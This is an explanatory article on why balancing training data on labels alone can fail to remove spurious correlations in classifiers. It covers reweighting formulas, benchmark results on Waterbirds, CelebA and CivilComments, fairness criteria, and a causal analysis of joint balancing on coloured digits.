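# Why balancing training data on one variable can fail to remove spurious dependence in classifiers

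## What balancing changes in training data, and how its success is judged

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as an animal's name to a photograph or a diagnosis to an X-ray. Training adjusts the program until its answers match the known labels of many examples, and any pattern that improves the match can become part of the rule it uses to assign labels. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a program that detects grass will find most of the cows. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that recognition software identified cows on alpine pastures but missed or misclassified cows on a beach. A network may also make the reverse mistake and label a lush hillside with no animal on it a "herd of grazing sheep", an example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

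The label, Y, is what the classifier has to predict, here the animal. An attribute, Z, is another recorded property of the example, here the background, that should not affect the prediction. A spurious dependence is a statistical link between label and attribute that holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the classifier. A shortcut is a decision rule that exploits such a link.

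Some spurious dependences exist in the world, as Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. Water birds, for example, really do spend more of their time on water. Others come from the way the data was collected. If every picture of a water bird happens to carry a photographer's signature and no picture of a land bird does, the signature predicts the label perfectly even though it has nothing to do with the type of bird. Whether a link is spurious depends on the classifier's purpose. Somebody who wanted to sort pictures by habitat would regard the background as relevant and the bird as a distraction. Ordinary training doesn't take that purpose into account. It rewards correct answers however the classifier reaches them, and in pictures of cows, the grass is often easier to learn than the cow's anatomy.

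The problem persists in larger models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) assembled 124 types of spurious dependence from real image-question sets, and the best of the 15 vision-language models tested answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. This figure does not measure general accuracy, because the collection began with questions that one such model, GPT-4o, had already got wrong. Newer models have also since replaced those tested. Still, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a model may answer from the background even when the object is absent.

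### Balancing the label, the attribute, or the two together

Balancing is a remedy that works on the composition of the training data. It starts from a table that counts how often each label occurs with each attribute value. One combination, such as cows on sand, is a cell. (Much of the literature says "group".) Suppose a training set holds 800 photographs of cows and camels, on grass and on sand:

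| | Grass (Z=1) | Sand (Z=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow (Y=1) | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Camel (Y=0) | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 800 |

Label balancing, also known as class balancing, makes all labels equally frequent overall. Attribute balancing does the same for attribute values. Neither would change a dataset of 400 cow pictures and 400 camel pictures in which half of the 800 pictures show grass and half show sand. But if three quarters of the cows and only one quarter of the camels stand on grass, a classifier that uses only the background labels 600 pictures correctly.

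Joint balancing goes after the link itself. It makes label and attribute statistically independent, so that the share of cows is the same on grass as on sand. One way to do this is to give every example in a cell the weight

w(y,z) = P(Y=y) P(Z=z) / P(Y=y, Z=z).

The numerator is the frequency the cell would have if label and attribute were independent, and the denominator is its actual frequency. The weight is (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.375 = 2/3 for cows on grass and (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.125 = 2 for camels on grass. Camels on sand also get 2/3, and cows on sand get 2. After weighting, the cells of 300 and the cells of 100 all count as 200, so the total is still 800. Predicting the animal from the ground is now right half the time, no better than guessing.

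The formula comes from research on discrimination. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call the method reweighing and credit an earlier paper with proposing it. In their example of ten job applicants, employers accepted four of the five men and two of the five women. The method gives a weight of 1.5 to each accepted woman, 0.67 to each rejected woman, 0.75 to each accepted man and 2 to the one rejected man. After weighting, each sex has three acceptances and two rejections. The cells are unequal because the method keeps the overall acceptance rate at 60%. They come out equal only when the label and the attribute were each evenly split in the original data, as in the 800 photographs. The method is now a standard tool, and the software toolkit AIF360 includes it with the stated purpose "to ensure fairness before classification",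 though a reweighted table cannot guarantee fairness.

"Group balancing" has at least two meanings in the literature. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean making the attribute uniform. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean training with an equal number of examples in every cell. On the 800 photographs, the first method changes nothing, while the second removes the spurious dependence entirely.

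"Balancing on one variable" is also ambiguous. It can mean equalising how often each label appears while ignoring every attribute, or making the label independent of one attribute, such as the background, while leaving everything else, including the time of day and the type of camera, as it was.

Balancing the label alone scales a whole row of the table by one number, so the share of cows that stand on grass stays the same, but the totals for the attribute can change and become less even. Schrouff and colleagues give an example in proportions, restated here for 1,200 photographs. There are 300 cows, all on grass, and 900 camels, 300 of them on grass and 600 on sand, so grass and sand each appear in 600 photographs. Randomly discarding 600 camels to match the 300 cows leaves about 100 camels on grass and 200 on sand. Grass therefore rises from half of the photographs to about two thirds, or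 400 of the remaining 600. The share of grass changes by (1/2 − P(Y=1)) times the difference between the two labels' shares of grass, where Y=1 denotes cows, which here gives 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. Label balancing makes an existing imbalance in the attribute worse whenever the rarer label goes with the more common attribute value.

### Subsampling, upsampling and reweighting

Each kind of balancing sets a target that can be reached in several ways. Subsampling discards examples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) formally defines it for cells as keeping a random subset of each cell, equal in size to the smallest cell. This reduces the 800 photographs to four cells of 100, discarding half the data. Upsampling keeps every example but draws those in small cells more often during training, so each photograph of a cow on sand is drawn three times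 as often as each photograph of a cow on grass. Reweighting leaves the sampling unchanged and instead adjusts the loss, the measure of how wrong a prediction is, which training is meant to reduce. The loss on a cow on sand is multiplied by two and the loss on a cow on grass by two-thirds, again a ratio of three to one.

All three techniques have the same goal in expectation. LaBonte and colleagues explicitly state that upsampling and reweighting are equivalent in this sense, though the techniques can produce different results in real training on finite data. LaBonte and colleagues also warn that the terms vary between papers. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses "reweighting" for what they call upsampling.

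Every balancing technique has two limits. First, every cell must contain at least one example. If the collection contains no cow on sand, the weight formula divides by zero, and there is nothing to draw more often. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021), which uses the same weights, therefore assumes that every combination occurs. Second, and easier to overlook, balancing changes how much each cell counts but not what it contains. If all 100 photographs of cows on sand were taken at dusk, giving each one double weight adds none taken at other times of day.

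### What counts as success

An even table is only a means, so balancing is judged by the classifier that training produces. The most common measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the cell where it does worst. The program that looks only at the ground scores 75% on the original 800 photographs, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it calls every cow on sand a camel.

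Makar and colleagues call a classifier risk-invariant if its risk, or expected loss, stays the same when the link between label and attribute changes but the frequency of the labels and the appearance of each cell do not. The ground-only program is not risk-invariant, since it is right 75% of the time in the training proportions, 50% where animal and ground are independent, and 25% where the proportions are reversed. Even a coin toss is risk-invariant, so Makar and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest risk among all those that are risk-invariant.

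Fairness research adds three criteria. Demographic parity requires the classifier to make each prediction at the same rate for every attribute value. Equalized odds requires that predictions do not depend on the attribute among examples with the same label. Predictive parity requires that the true label does not depend on the attribute among examples with the same prediction. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) call these criteria independence, separation and sufficiency, respectively, in *The more the merrier*.

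These are different goals, as three simple classifiers show when they face the original, unbalanced 800 photographs:

| Classifier | Worst-group accuracy | Risk-invariant | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Looks only at the ground | 0% | no | no | no | trivially |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | yes | yes | yes | no |

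The classifier that makes no mistakes violates demographic parity, because it says "cow" for 75% of the grass pictures and 25% of the sand pictures. The coin satisfies demographic parity but fails predictive parity, because 75% of the grass pictures it calls cows are cows, compared with 25% of the sand pictures. The ground-only program satisfies predictive parity only because every picture it calls a cow is a grass picture, which leaves no sand pictures with the same prediction to compare. Equalized odds and risk invariance are closely related. If predictions for cows are the same on grass and on sand, moving cows from one to the other cannot change the loss.

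The right criterion depends on how the classifier will be used, so a claim that balancing "works" is incomplete unless it names the criterion. Kamiran and Calders aimed at demographic parity and measured discrimination as the difference in acceptance rates, which was 40 percentage points among their ten applicants. For loans, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues advise against demographic parity and recommend equalized odds instead. People in different groups may repay at different rates, and a default hurts the client more than the bank, so equal approval rates could worsen the harm they are meant to prevent.

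### Causal graphs and independence penalties

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. It shows where a dependence came from, which a table of counts does not. One possible source is a common cause. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of product type in a shop's reviews. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and books may then collect both warmer reviews and more votes for helpfulness. Warmth and helpfulness would be correlated across the whole shop, although neither causes the other. The part of the correlation that comes from product type disappears when only book reviews are considered.

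A common effect behaves in the opposite way. Two unrelated causes of the same effect become associated when we look only at cases in which the effect took a particular value. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies reach that number, but only excellent horror films do. Horror is associated with high scores in this dataset because of how the films were selected, even if it isn't among films in general.

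The causal direction between input and label also matters. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two cases. In a causal task, the input causes the label, as when readers vote a product review helpful because of its text. In an anti-causal task, the label causes the input. The paper's example is a handwritten digit, where a person intends to write a 7 and that intention produces the image. Recognising animals is also anti-causal, because being a cow makes the picture look like a cow.

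Different parts of an image or a text also have different places in the causal graph. The core signal, such as the shape of the animal, is linked to the label and has no causal link to the attribute. The background pixels depend only on the attribute. An entangled signal depends on both the label and the attribute. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a bear's fur colour, which depends on the animal and on where it lives.

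The table of 800 photographs doesn't show how the association arose. Counts of 300, 100, 100 and 300 can arise because farmers keep cows on pastures, or because a picture editor rejected most cows on sand as untypical. The weights are 2/3 and 2 in either case, but whether they remove the classifier's shortcut depends on the causal graph. More statistics on the same variables may not identify that graph because, as Schölkopf and colleagues note, patterns of independence in observed data typically fit more than one.

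An alternative to balancing leaves the data unchanged and adds a term to the loss that penalises predictions for depending on the attribute. This term is called an independence penalty, or regularization. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus α times a measure of the gap between predictions for different attribute values, where α sets how heavily the gap counts. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference between the averages of any function in a large class over two sets of predictions. With a rich enough class, the MMD is zero only if both sets have the same distribution.

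The penalty has two versions, and choosing between them requires the causal graph. The marginal version compares predictions on all grass pictures with predictions on all sand pictures, which pushes towards demographic parity. The conditional version makes this comparison separately for cows and camels and adds the two gaps, which pushes towards equalized odds. Veitch and colleagues studied classifiers whose predictions would not change if only the attribute changed. In an anti-causal task, such a classifier must satisfy the conditional version. In a causal task where the label and attribute share a common cause and there is no selection, it must satisfy the marginal version. Using the wrong version may leave the shortcut in place, or it "may throw away more information than is required".

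The cow photographs show how that loss arises. The task is anti-causal, and on the original 800 pictures a marginal penalty would count against even a classifier that is always right, because it predicts "cow" more often on grass. Makar and colleagues avoid this by combining the two remedies, applying the weights before computing the penalty. In the weighted data, cows make up half the pictures on each background, so the same penalty is zero for the correct classifier.

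## Birds and hair colour: balancing the labels alone

Label balancing is the easiest kind of balancing because nobody has to record the attribute. Getting as many cows as camels only requires counting the animals. Because label balancing ignores the background, it cannot remove a spurious dependence. It treats all cows alike and all camels alike, so the gap between the share of cows on grass, P(Z=1|Y=1), and the share of camels on grass, P(Z=1|Y=0), doesn't change, apart from small chance shifts when subsampling.

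A dataset can contain a strong shortcut even when its labels are already balanced. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing language models, labels each pair by whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Each of the three labels covers a third of the pairs, so balancing the labels would change nothing. But in Idrissi and colleagues' counts, 16% of the contradictions have "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" in the second sentence, compared with 2 to 3% of the other pairs. A pair with one of these words is therefore a contradiction about three times in four.

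### When the attribute becomes less even

The totals for the attribute do change, and the change is easy to derive. Let p = P(Y=1) be the share of cows in the data, a = E[Z|Y=1] the share of cows on grass, and b = E[Z|Y=0] the share of camels on grass. Since Z is either 0 or 1, its average E[Z] is simply the share of pictures with grass. Before balancing,

E[Z] = pa + (1 − p)b.

After balancing, each label makes up half of the data, so

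E_balanced[Z] = (a + b)/2.

The second line minus the first is (1/2 − p)(a − b). Measured from an even split, the result is

E_balanced[Z] − 1/2 = (E[Z] − 1/2) − (P(Y=1) − 1/2)(E[Z|Y=1] − E[Z|Y=0]).

Here E[Z] − 1/2 is the attribute's original lean, and subtracting the product shifts it. If the shift is in the same direction as the lean, the attribute's mean ends up further from one half. Schrouff and colleagues state this as Proposition A.1. The mean moves further away if Y=1 and Z=1 are negatively correlated and either both common or both rare, or if they are positively correlated and one is common while the other is rare.

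The proposition gives a sufficient condition, and the formula covers two further cases. If an attribute starts at exactly one half, any shift makes it less balanced. A shift against the lean also makes the attribute less balanced when the shift is more than twice as large as the lean, because it overshoots one half.

The 1,200 photographs of cows and camels started at exactly one half. With all the cows and a third of the camels on grass, a − b is 2/3, and balancing raised the share of grass to two thirds. (The appendix by Schrouff and colleagues prints one third at one point, which is the share of sand, but has the correct shift of 1/6 further on.) The correlation between label and attribute also rises. For two variables with values 0 and 1 it equals

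(a − b) × √[P(Y=1)P(Y=0) / (P(Z=1)P(Z=0))],

which is 2/3 × √(3/4), or about 0.58, before balancing and 2/3 × √(9/8), or about 0.71, after it.

Balancing also makes the shortcut more useful. In the original 1,200 pictures, a program that always answers "camel" is right 75% of the time. Using the ground as well doesn't improve on that, since half of the animals on grass are cows and half are camels. In the 600 pictures left after subsampling, always giving the same answer is right only 50% of the time, while answering "cow" on grass and "camel" on sand is right 83% of the time. Balancing therefore increases the accuracy a network can gain from the ground alone from zero to 33 points.

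Balancing the label can also make the attribute's distribution more even. Schrouff and colleagues simulated 5,000 examples in which the label Y and the attribute Z had a common cause and about 68% of examples had Y=1. They varied how common Z=1 was. Balancing the label brought the attribute closer to an even split when Z=1 was also common, but moved it further away when Z=1 was rare.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments

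Much of the experimental work on label balancing uses the same few datasets. To make Waterbirds, researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The label is whether the species lives on land or on water, and the attribute is whether the background shows land or water. In the training data, about 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. CelebA contains celebrity portraits. Its label is whether the person has blond hair, and its attribute is gender, recorded as male or female. CivilComments contains comments from online forums. Its label is whether a comment is toxic, and its attribute is whether the comment mentions any of eight identities, such as female, black or Muslim.

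All three have uneven labels. There are 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, 5.7 people with other hair for every blond person, and 7.8 neutral comments for every toxic one. The cell counts that LaBonte and colleagues list for the two image datasets show what happens when someone subsamples the larger label down to the size of the smaller one:

| Cell | Original images | Share | After label subsampling | Share |
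|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | about 1,057 | 47.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | about 56 | 2.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 56 | 2.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1,057 | 47.5% |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | about 12,550 | 25.9% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | about 11,717 | 24.1% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 22,880 | 47.1% |
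| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 1,387 | 2.9% |

Balancing the labels alone strengthens the correlation between label and attribute in all three datasets, even where it brings the attribute closer to an even split. In Waterbirds, the share of pictures with water backgrounds rises from 26% to 50%, so both label and attribute are evenly split, but the correlation rises from 0.87 to 0.90. In CivilComments, the share of comments that mention an identity rises from 40% to 48%, while the correlation rises from 0.13 to 0.20. In CelebA, the share of men moves further from half, from 42% to 27%, and the correlation rises from 0.31 to 0.48 (ignoring the sign).

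In the experiments, label subsampling hurt on the birds and helped on the faces, the opposite of what one would expect from these totals.

### Subsampling hurts on the birds and helps on the faces

LaBonte and colleagues took networks already trained on large general collections and fine-tuned them, or continued their training, on each dataset. For the images they used ConvNeXt-V2 Base, which has 88 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. For the comments they used BERT Base, a language model with 109 million. They compared training without balancing to balancing the labels by subsampling, upsampling or reweighting, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, on Waterbirds and 20 on the other two datasets. They deliberately did not stop training early, and on CelebA they took about three times as many training steps as is usual.

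On Waterbirds, subsampling the landbirds to balance the labels lowered worst-group accuracy. The reported reason is the loss of pictures of landbirds on water. This group is small but belongs to the larger label, so cutting the landbirds by a factor of 3.31 reduces it from 184 pictures to about 56. Those 184 pictures were the network's main evidence that a bird in front of water can be a landbird. The landbirds on land shrink by the same factor, but more than a thousand of them remain.

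CelebA's larger label, non-blond, has no such cell. Non-blond women and non-blond men are about equally common, and more than 11,000 of each remain after subsampling. The rare cell, blond men, belongs to the smaller label, so subsampling removes none of it and its share of the data more than triples. Worst-group accuracy rose. The same pattern appeared in repeats of the image experiments with two other families of network, ResNet and Swin Transformer, although the accuracies differed.

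Label balancing helps on CelebA even though it leaves the link between hair colour and gender in place. Blond men are hard to classify because blond people are rare in the data and few of them are men. Label balancing addresses only the first problem. It multiplies the odds of being blond by 5.7 for both men and women, so a network trained on the balanced data is more likely to predict "blond" for anyone. The odds for women remain about 15 times the odds for men.

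LaBonte and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% for subsampling on CelebA. The test set contains only 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group, sampling error alone makes the figure uncertain by about three percentage points. Small differences between techniques on CelebA therefore deserve little weight.

### Upsampling and reweighting collapse over long training

On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under upsampling and reweighting fell steeply as training went on, and ended up no better than without balancing, even though keeping all the data, as both techniques do, should be an advantage. LaBonte and colleagues call this "catastrophic collapse". It explains why some of the same researchers, who used upsampling in earlier work, had seen worst-group accuracy fall on these two datasets, which they could not account for at the time.

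They propose that the cause is overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning a rule that carries over to new ones. Upsampling could lead to this by repeating the photographs of blond people more often than the others. Suppose an epoch of upsampling on CelebA has 162,770 draws, the same as the number of photographs. Half of the draws go to the 24,267 photographs of blond people and half to the 138,503 others. Each blond photograph is then drawn 3.4 times per epoch on average, and each of the others 0.6 times. Over 20 epochs, that makes about 67 times for each blond photograph and 12 for each of the others.

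Each of the 22,880 images of blond women is drawn as often as each of the 1,387 images of blond men. The shortcut through gender already helps with the women but fails on the men, and a large network can drive its training loss towards zero by memorising the men's individual faces. At test time, it still relies on the shortcut for blond men who were not in the training data. This explanation fits the observations, but LaBonte and colleagues offer it as a belief and did not test it separately.

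The collapse also matters for theory. Upsampling and reweighting are equivalent in expectation, and they did behave alike. Earlier theoretical work had shown that subsampling and upsampling cells are also equivalent, assuming access to the full data distribution. That equivalence may not hold for a finite dataset and a network that may have more parameters than there are examples.

### Mixing the two techniques

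Subsampling loses rare examples from the larger label, and upsampling repeats rare examples from the smaller one too often. LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined them. Their mixture method discards random examples of the larger label until the labels reach a milder ratio, such as two to one, and then upsamples the smaller label until the two are equal. Discarding down to one to one would be plain subsampling, and keeping the original ratio would be plain upsampling.

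On Waterbirds, the mixture worked best at a ratio of two landbirds to one waterbird. This keeps 2,226 landbirds, about 111 of them on water, which is twice as many as subsampling keeps. Training then draws each waterbird only twice as often as each landbird. Worst-group accuracy was 81.1%, versus 79.9% for upsampling. On CivilComments, a ratio of three to one reached 77.6%. The mixture beat all three ordinary techniques on both datasets. On CelebA, it made the collapse considerably less severe but did not beat subsampling.

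Discarding data was a necessary part of the method. A variant kept the full dataset and drew examples with the more common label only two or three times as often as those with the less common one. It did less well because the labels the network saw were still uneven.

The choice of balancing technique is no less important for larger networks. The team trained six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and five of BERT, starting at about 3 million parameters. With a suitable form of label balancing, larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 percentage points among networks that fitted their training data perfectly and up to 40 among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable technique, worst-group accuracy stayed the same or fell as networks grew, and the harm was most severe on CivilComments.

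Even with the best label balancing, the networks still represented the rare cells differently. The researchers measured how widely the features spread within each cell, where features are the numbers a network computes from an input just before it outputs a label. Within a given label, the rare cell almost always had the larger spread along its main direction. This could plausibly explain the remaining gap in accuracy, but the evidence so far is only a correlation.

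### Stopping early, and the labels it needs

The other way to avoid the collapse is early stopping, which means checking the network on separate validation data during training and keeping the version that did best. Idrissi and colleagues relied on it. They tried 50 combinations of training settings per method, ran each five times, and picked the settings and the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their results, in per cent, look much better for upsampling:

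| Training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 |
| Label subsampling | 82.4 | 79.9 | 51.2 |
| Label upsampling | 86.1 | 82.9 | 67.5 |

Balancing the cells instead of the labels worked even better on all three datasets. Among the methods that ignore the attribute, only the poor result of subsampling on CivilComments was statistically significant, so the gains from label upsampling are suggestive at best.

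Idrissi and colleagues concluded that nobody should use label subsampling. LaBonte and colleagues disagree, partly because of differences in set-up. On CelebA, subsampling looked good compared with methods that had collapsed, but it looks ordinary when those methods are stopped before they collapse. Both studies found that it hurts performance on Waterbirds. The drop on CivilComments is harder to explain, because 38% of the neutral comments mention an identity, so the larger label has no very small group that subsampling could shrink further.

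Early stopping works partly because it has a similar effect to subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues point out that k random draws from N examples include only N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^k) different ones on average. In the first epoch of label upsampling on CelebA, the network would train on more than 96% of the blond photographs but only 44% of the others. If training stops soon afterwards, many of the non-blond photographs will have had little effect on the network.

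However, Idrissi and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on the validation data to decide when to stop training, which requires someone to record the attribute for that data. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 13 percentage points for label upsampling and by 24 for label subsampling, averaged over these three datasets and MultiNLI. This makes label balancing much less appealing as a method that doesn't need the attribute. LaBonte and colleagues partly solved this problem by choosing among balancing techniques based on accuracy on the worst label, which doesn't require the attribute. On all three datasets, this led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy.

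### Later tests

The most direct follow-up comes from an overlapping team, so it is more a repetition than an independent check. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) again found that worst-group accuracy collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments under upsampling and reweighting. It also collapsed when they used the recorded attributes to balance the cells, so the collapse cannot be a side effect of ignoring the attribute. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the damage from subsampling disappeared once they subsampled cells instead of labels, which supports the explanation that the small cell of landbirds on water caused it.

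Hill and colleagues also found that average accuracy barely differed between most of the balancing techniques, even where worst-group accuracy differed widely, so someone who tracked only the average would have missed the collapse. Retraining only the last layer of a collapsed network on balanced data brought its worst-group accuracy back up.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly splits the training data into groups and balances each split. On Waterbirds, the rarest group soon has only about 100 pictures, so subsampling would have left the network too little training data, and weighting the loss gave the most stable worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, weighting made training unstable and subsampling worked better. These groups are not defined by label alone, but the choice of technique for each dataset matches what LaBonte and colleagues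 would have recommended.

The result also depends on which groups are balanced. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) resampled four datasets, including CelebA and CivilComments, using several groupings of the examples. Some groupings improved on ordinary training, while others lowered worst-group accuracy and widened the gap between the best and worst groups.

### Label balancing and fairness

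When the attribute is gender or ethnicity, balancing that strengthens its link with the label raises a question of fairness. In the original CelebA data, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. After label balancing, the figures are 65% and 11%, so the difference grows from 22 to 54 percentage points. Kamiran and Calders measured discrimination by this kind of difference. If the label were a job offer, label balancing would have more than doubled the discrimination in the training data.

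*Fair Class Balancing* (Yan, Kao and Ferrara, 2020) reported that common balancing techniques made unfairness worse in real-world data. Schrouff and colleagues try to express that observation as a formula in Proposition A.1. Yan and colleagues propose a remedy that still doesn't use the attribute. It groups similar examples into clusters and treats the clusters as stand-ins for the unrecorded groups. This can work only to the extent that people with the same attribute value resemble each other in the recorded data.

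Other studies have found the opposite effect. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, a popular form of upsampling that creates artificial examples of the rare label. The review treats the effect on fairness between demographic groups as unsettled. All but one of the comparative studies it found reported smaller disparities after upsampling, and the exception had mixed results. However, all of them concerned health care, and the search for fairness studies covered only PubMed, a database of medical literature. *Measuring fairness of synthetic oversampling on credit datasets* examined gender bias in four lending datasets and found that artificial examples changed the bias more for weak classifiers than for strong ones.

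The theoretical analysis in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) helps to explain why both outcomes are possible. It examines the true positive rate, the share of people with the positive label whom the classifier correctly identifies. If positive examples are scarce in one group, the classifier becomes less likely to predict "positive". Some people with the positive label then fall just short of its threshold, and if the disadvantaged group is over-represented among them, that group's true positive rate falls the most. By the same reasoning, balancing the labels could narrow the gap, because it makes the classifier more likely to predict the rarer label for everyone. But it would do so only if the disadvantaged group is over-represented near the threshold, and the groups would still have different rates of positive labels.

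*FairBalance* (2021) targets those rates. It argues that equalized odds requires the weighted proportions of the labels to be the same in every demographic group. This is too strong as a rule for all classifiers, since one that is always right satisfies equalized odds whatever the proportions are, but it is a reasonable guide for classifiers that make mistakes. Giving both labels equal weight within every group brought one measure of the gap close to zero on the training data in experiments on eight datasets with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Balancing the labels alone cannot achieve this when the groups start with different rates, because the weights have to depend on the attribute as well as the label.

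## Coloured digits: a case where joint balancing works

Unlike balancing the labels alone, joint balancing removes the link between label and attribute from the data, and under the right conditions the classifier then stops relying on the attribute. Schrouff and colleagues built a task that meets these conditions from MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. A network has to tell low digits (0 to 4, Y=0) from high digits (5 to 9, Y=1). The researchers replaced the top of each image with coloured noise, red for Z=0 and blue for Z=1. They also gave 2% of the images the wrong label, so reading every digit correctly would match only 98% of the labels.

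In the first training set, the colour goes with the label. Red noise appears on 95% of the images labelled low and on 10% of those labelled high. If the labels are evenly split, which is close to the truth, the 30,000 images divide like this:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Low digits | 14,250 | 750 |
| High digits | 1,500 | 13,500 |

A program that looks only at the colour gets 27,750 of them right, or 92.5%. The second training set also has 30,000 images, but colour and label are independent. Schrouff and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, a common type for images, on each set. They then tested both on 2,000 images in which half of each label was red and half blue:

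| | Confounded training data | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.717 | 0.880 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.380 | 0.836 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.539 | 0.018 |
| Accuracy of reading the colour from the network's features | 0.996 | 0.486 |

On images with the original colour proportions, the first network was right 93.7% of the time, barely better than colour alone. Together with the 71.7% in the table, this implies that it was right on about 98% of the images with the usual colour for their label and on about 46% of the rest. (The paper's appendix defines the worst group by colour alone, but an accuracy of 38% on one colour would then require more than 100% on the other, so the figure must refer to cells.)

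The equalized odds gap of 0.018 is the best evidence here that balancing worked. This gap is the difference between the average predictions for red and blue images with the same label, averaged over the two labels. A gap this small means that recolouring any proportion of the images would hardly change the average prediction for either label. The balanced network's similar accuracy on its own training distribution (87.1%) and on the test images (88.0%) is weak evidence, because colour and label are unrelated in both.

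For the last row of the table, the researchers froze each network and trained a single linear layer to predict the colour from its features. They used images in which colour and label were unrelated, because otherwise the layer could have inferred the colour from the digit. With the balanced network, the layer did no better than chance. Robust predictions don't require this result, because a network could encode the colour without using it to choose a label.

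The experiment makes balancing easier in one respect, because the researchers add the colour themselves and can produce as many blue low digits as they like. Balancing the first training set by subsampling would keep only about 3,000 images, a tenth of the data, because the smallest cell has 750.

### Three parts of an image

To explain the result, Schrouff and colleagues split the input X into three parts that must together account for all of it. The core signal is causally linked only to the label, the attribute signal only to the attribute, and the entangled signal to both. In the coloured digits, the pen strokes are the core signal, the noise is the attribute signal, and there is no entangled signal. The split only describes what a good classifier would use, so nobody has to separate the parts by hand, which is usually impossible with images.

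Let P be the distribution of the original data and Q the distribution after joint balancing:

P(X,Y,Z) = P(X|Y,Z) P(Y,Z)

Q(X,Y,Z) = P(X|Y,Z) P(Y) P(Z).

The first factor, which describes what the images in each cell look like, is the same in both. After training, the classifier may meet any mixture of the form

P′(X,Y,Z) = P(X|Y,Z) P′(Z|Y) P(Y).

Here the cells still look the same and the labels are as frequent as before, but the share of each label that is red or blue can take any value. The original and balanced data both belong to this family.

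The ideal classifier for the balanced data is f(X) = E_Q[Y|X], the probability that the label is "high" given the whole image. Write C for the core signal. C is a sufficient statistic for the label if

E_Q[Y|X] = E_Q[Y|C],

which means that somebody who knows the strokes learns nothing more about the label from the rest of the image. Proposition 4.2 then reads:

Suppose that, under Q, C is independent of Z given Y and is a sufficient statistic for Y. Then the predictor f(X) = E_Q[Y|X] is risk-invariant and optimal for the family of mixtures P′.

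The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". So the first condition requires that, among images with the same label, the strokes look the same whether the noise is red or blue.

The proof begins with how the strokes are distributed within one label in an arbitrary mixture. This is an average over the colours:

P′(C|Y) = Σ_z P′(C|Y,z) P′(z|Y).

The distribution within each cell is the same in every mixture, so Q(C|Y,z) can replace P′(C|Y,z) in the sum. The first condition makes this term independent of the colour z, so it equals Q(C|Y) and moves outside the sum. The remaining terms sum to one, so P′(C|Y) = Q(C|Y). Each label also has the same frequency in P′ and Q, so strokes and labels have the same joint distribution in both. Under the second condition, f depends on the image only through the strokes, so its loss depends only on strokes and label. Its expected loss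 is therefore the same in every mixture, which is the definition of risk invariance.

The paper's proof concludes that f is optimal in the sense of having the lowest risk in every mixture, which is too strong. In the original digit data, for example, colour helps to predict which images are mislabelled, so a classifier that also uses colour can have a lower risk there. Two weaker statements do hold. No other risk-invariant classifier has a lower risk than f, and no classifier has a lower worst-mixture risk than f. The second holds because the balanced data is one of the mixtures, and no classifier has a lower risk than f on it.

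### Checking the data before balancing

The proposition's conditions refer to the balanced data. Corollary 4.3 gives conditions on the data as collected, which helps when somebody can inspect the variables directly, as in a spreadsheet. Let R stand for the rest of the input, meaning the attribute signal and the entangled signal together:

If, under P, R is independent of {Y, C} given Z, and C is independent of Z given Y, then f(X) = E_Q[Y|X] is risk-invariant and optimal for the same family.

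In the digit task, the first condition is that the noise is independent of the strokes and the label among images of the same colour. The second condition is the same as before.

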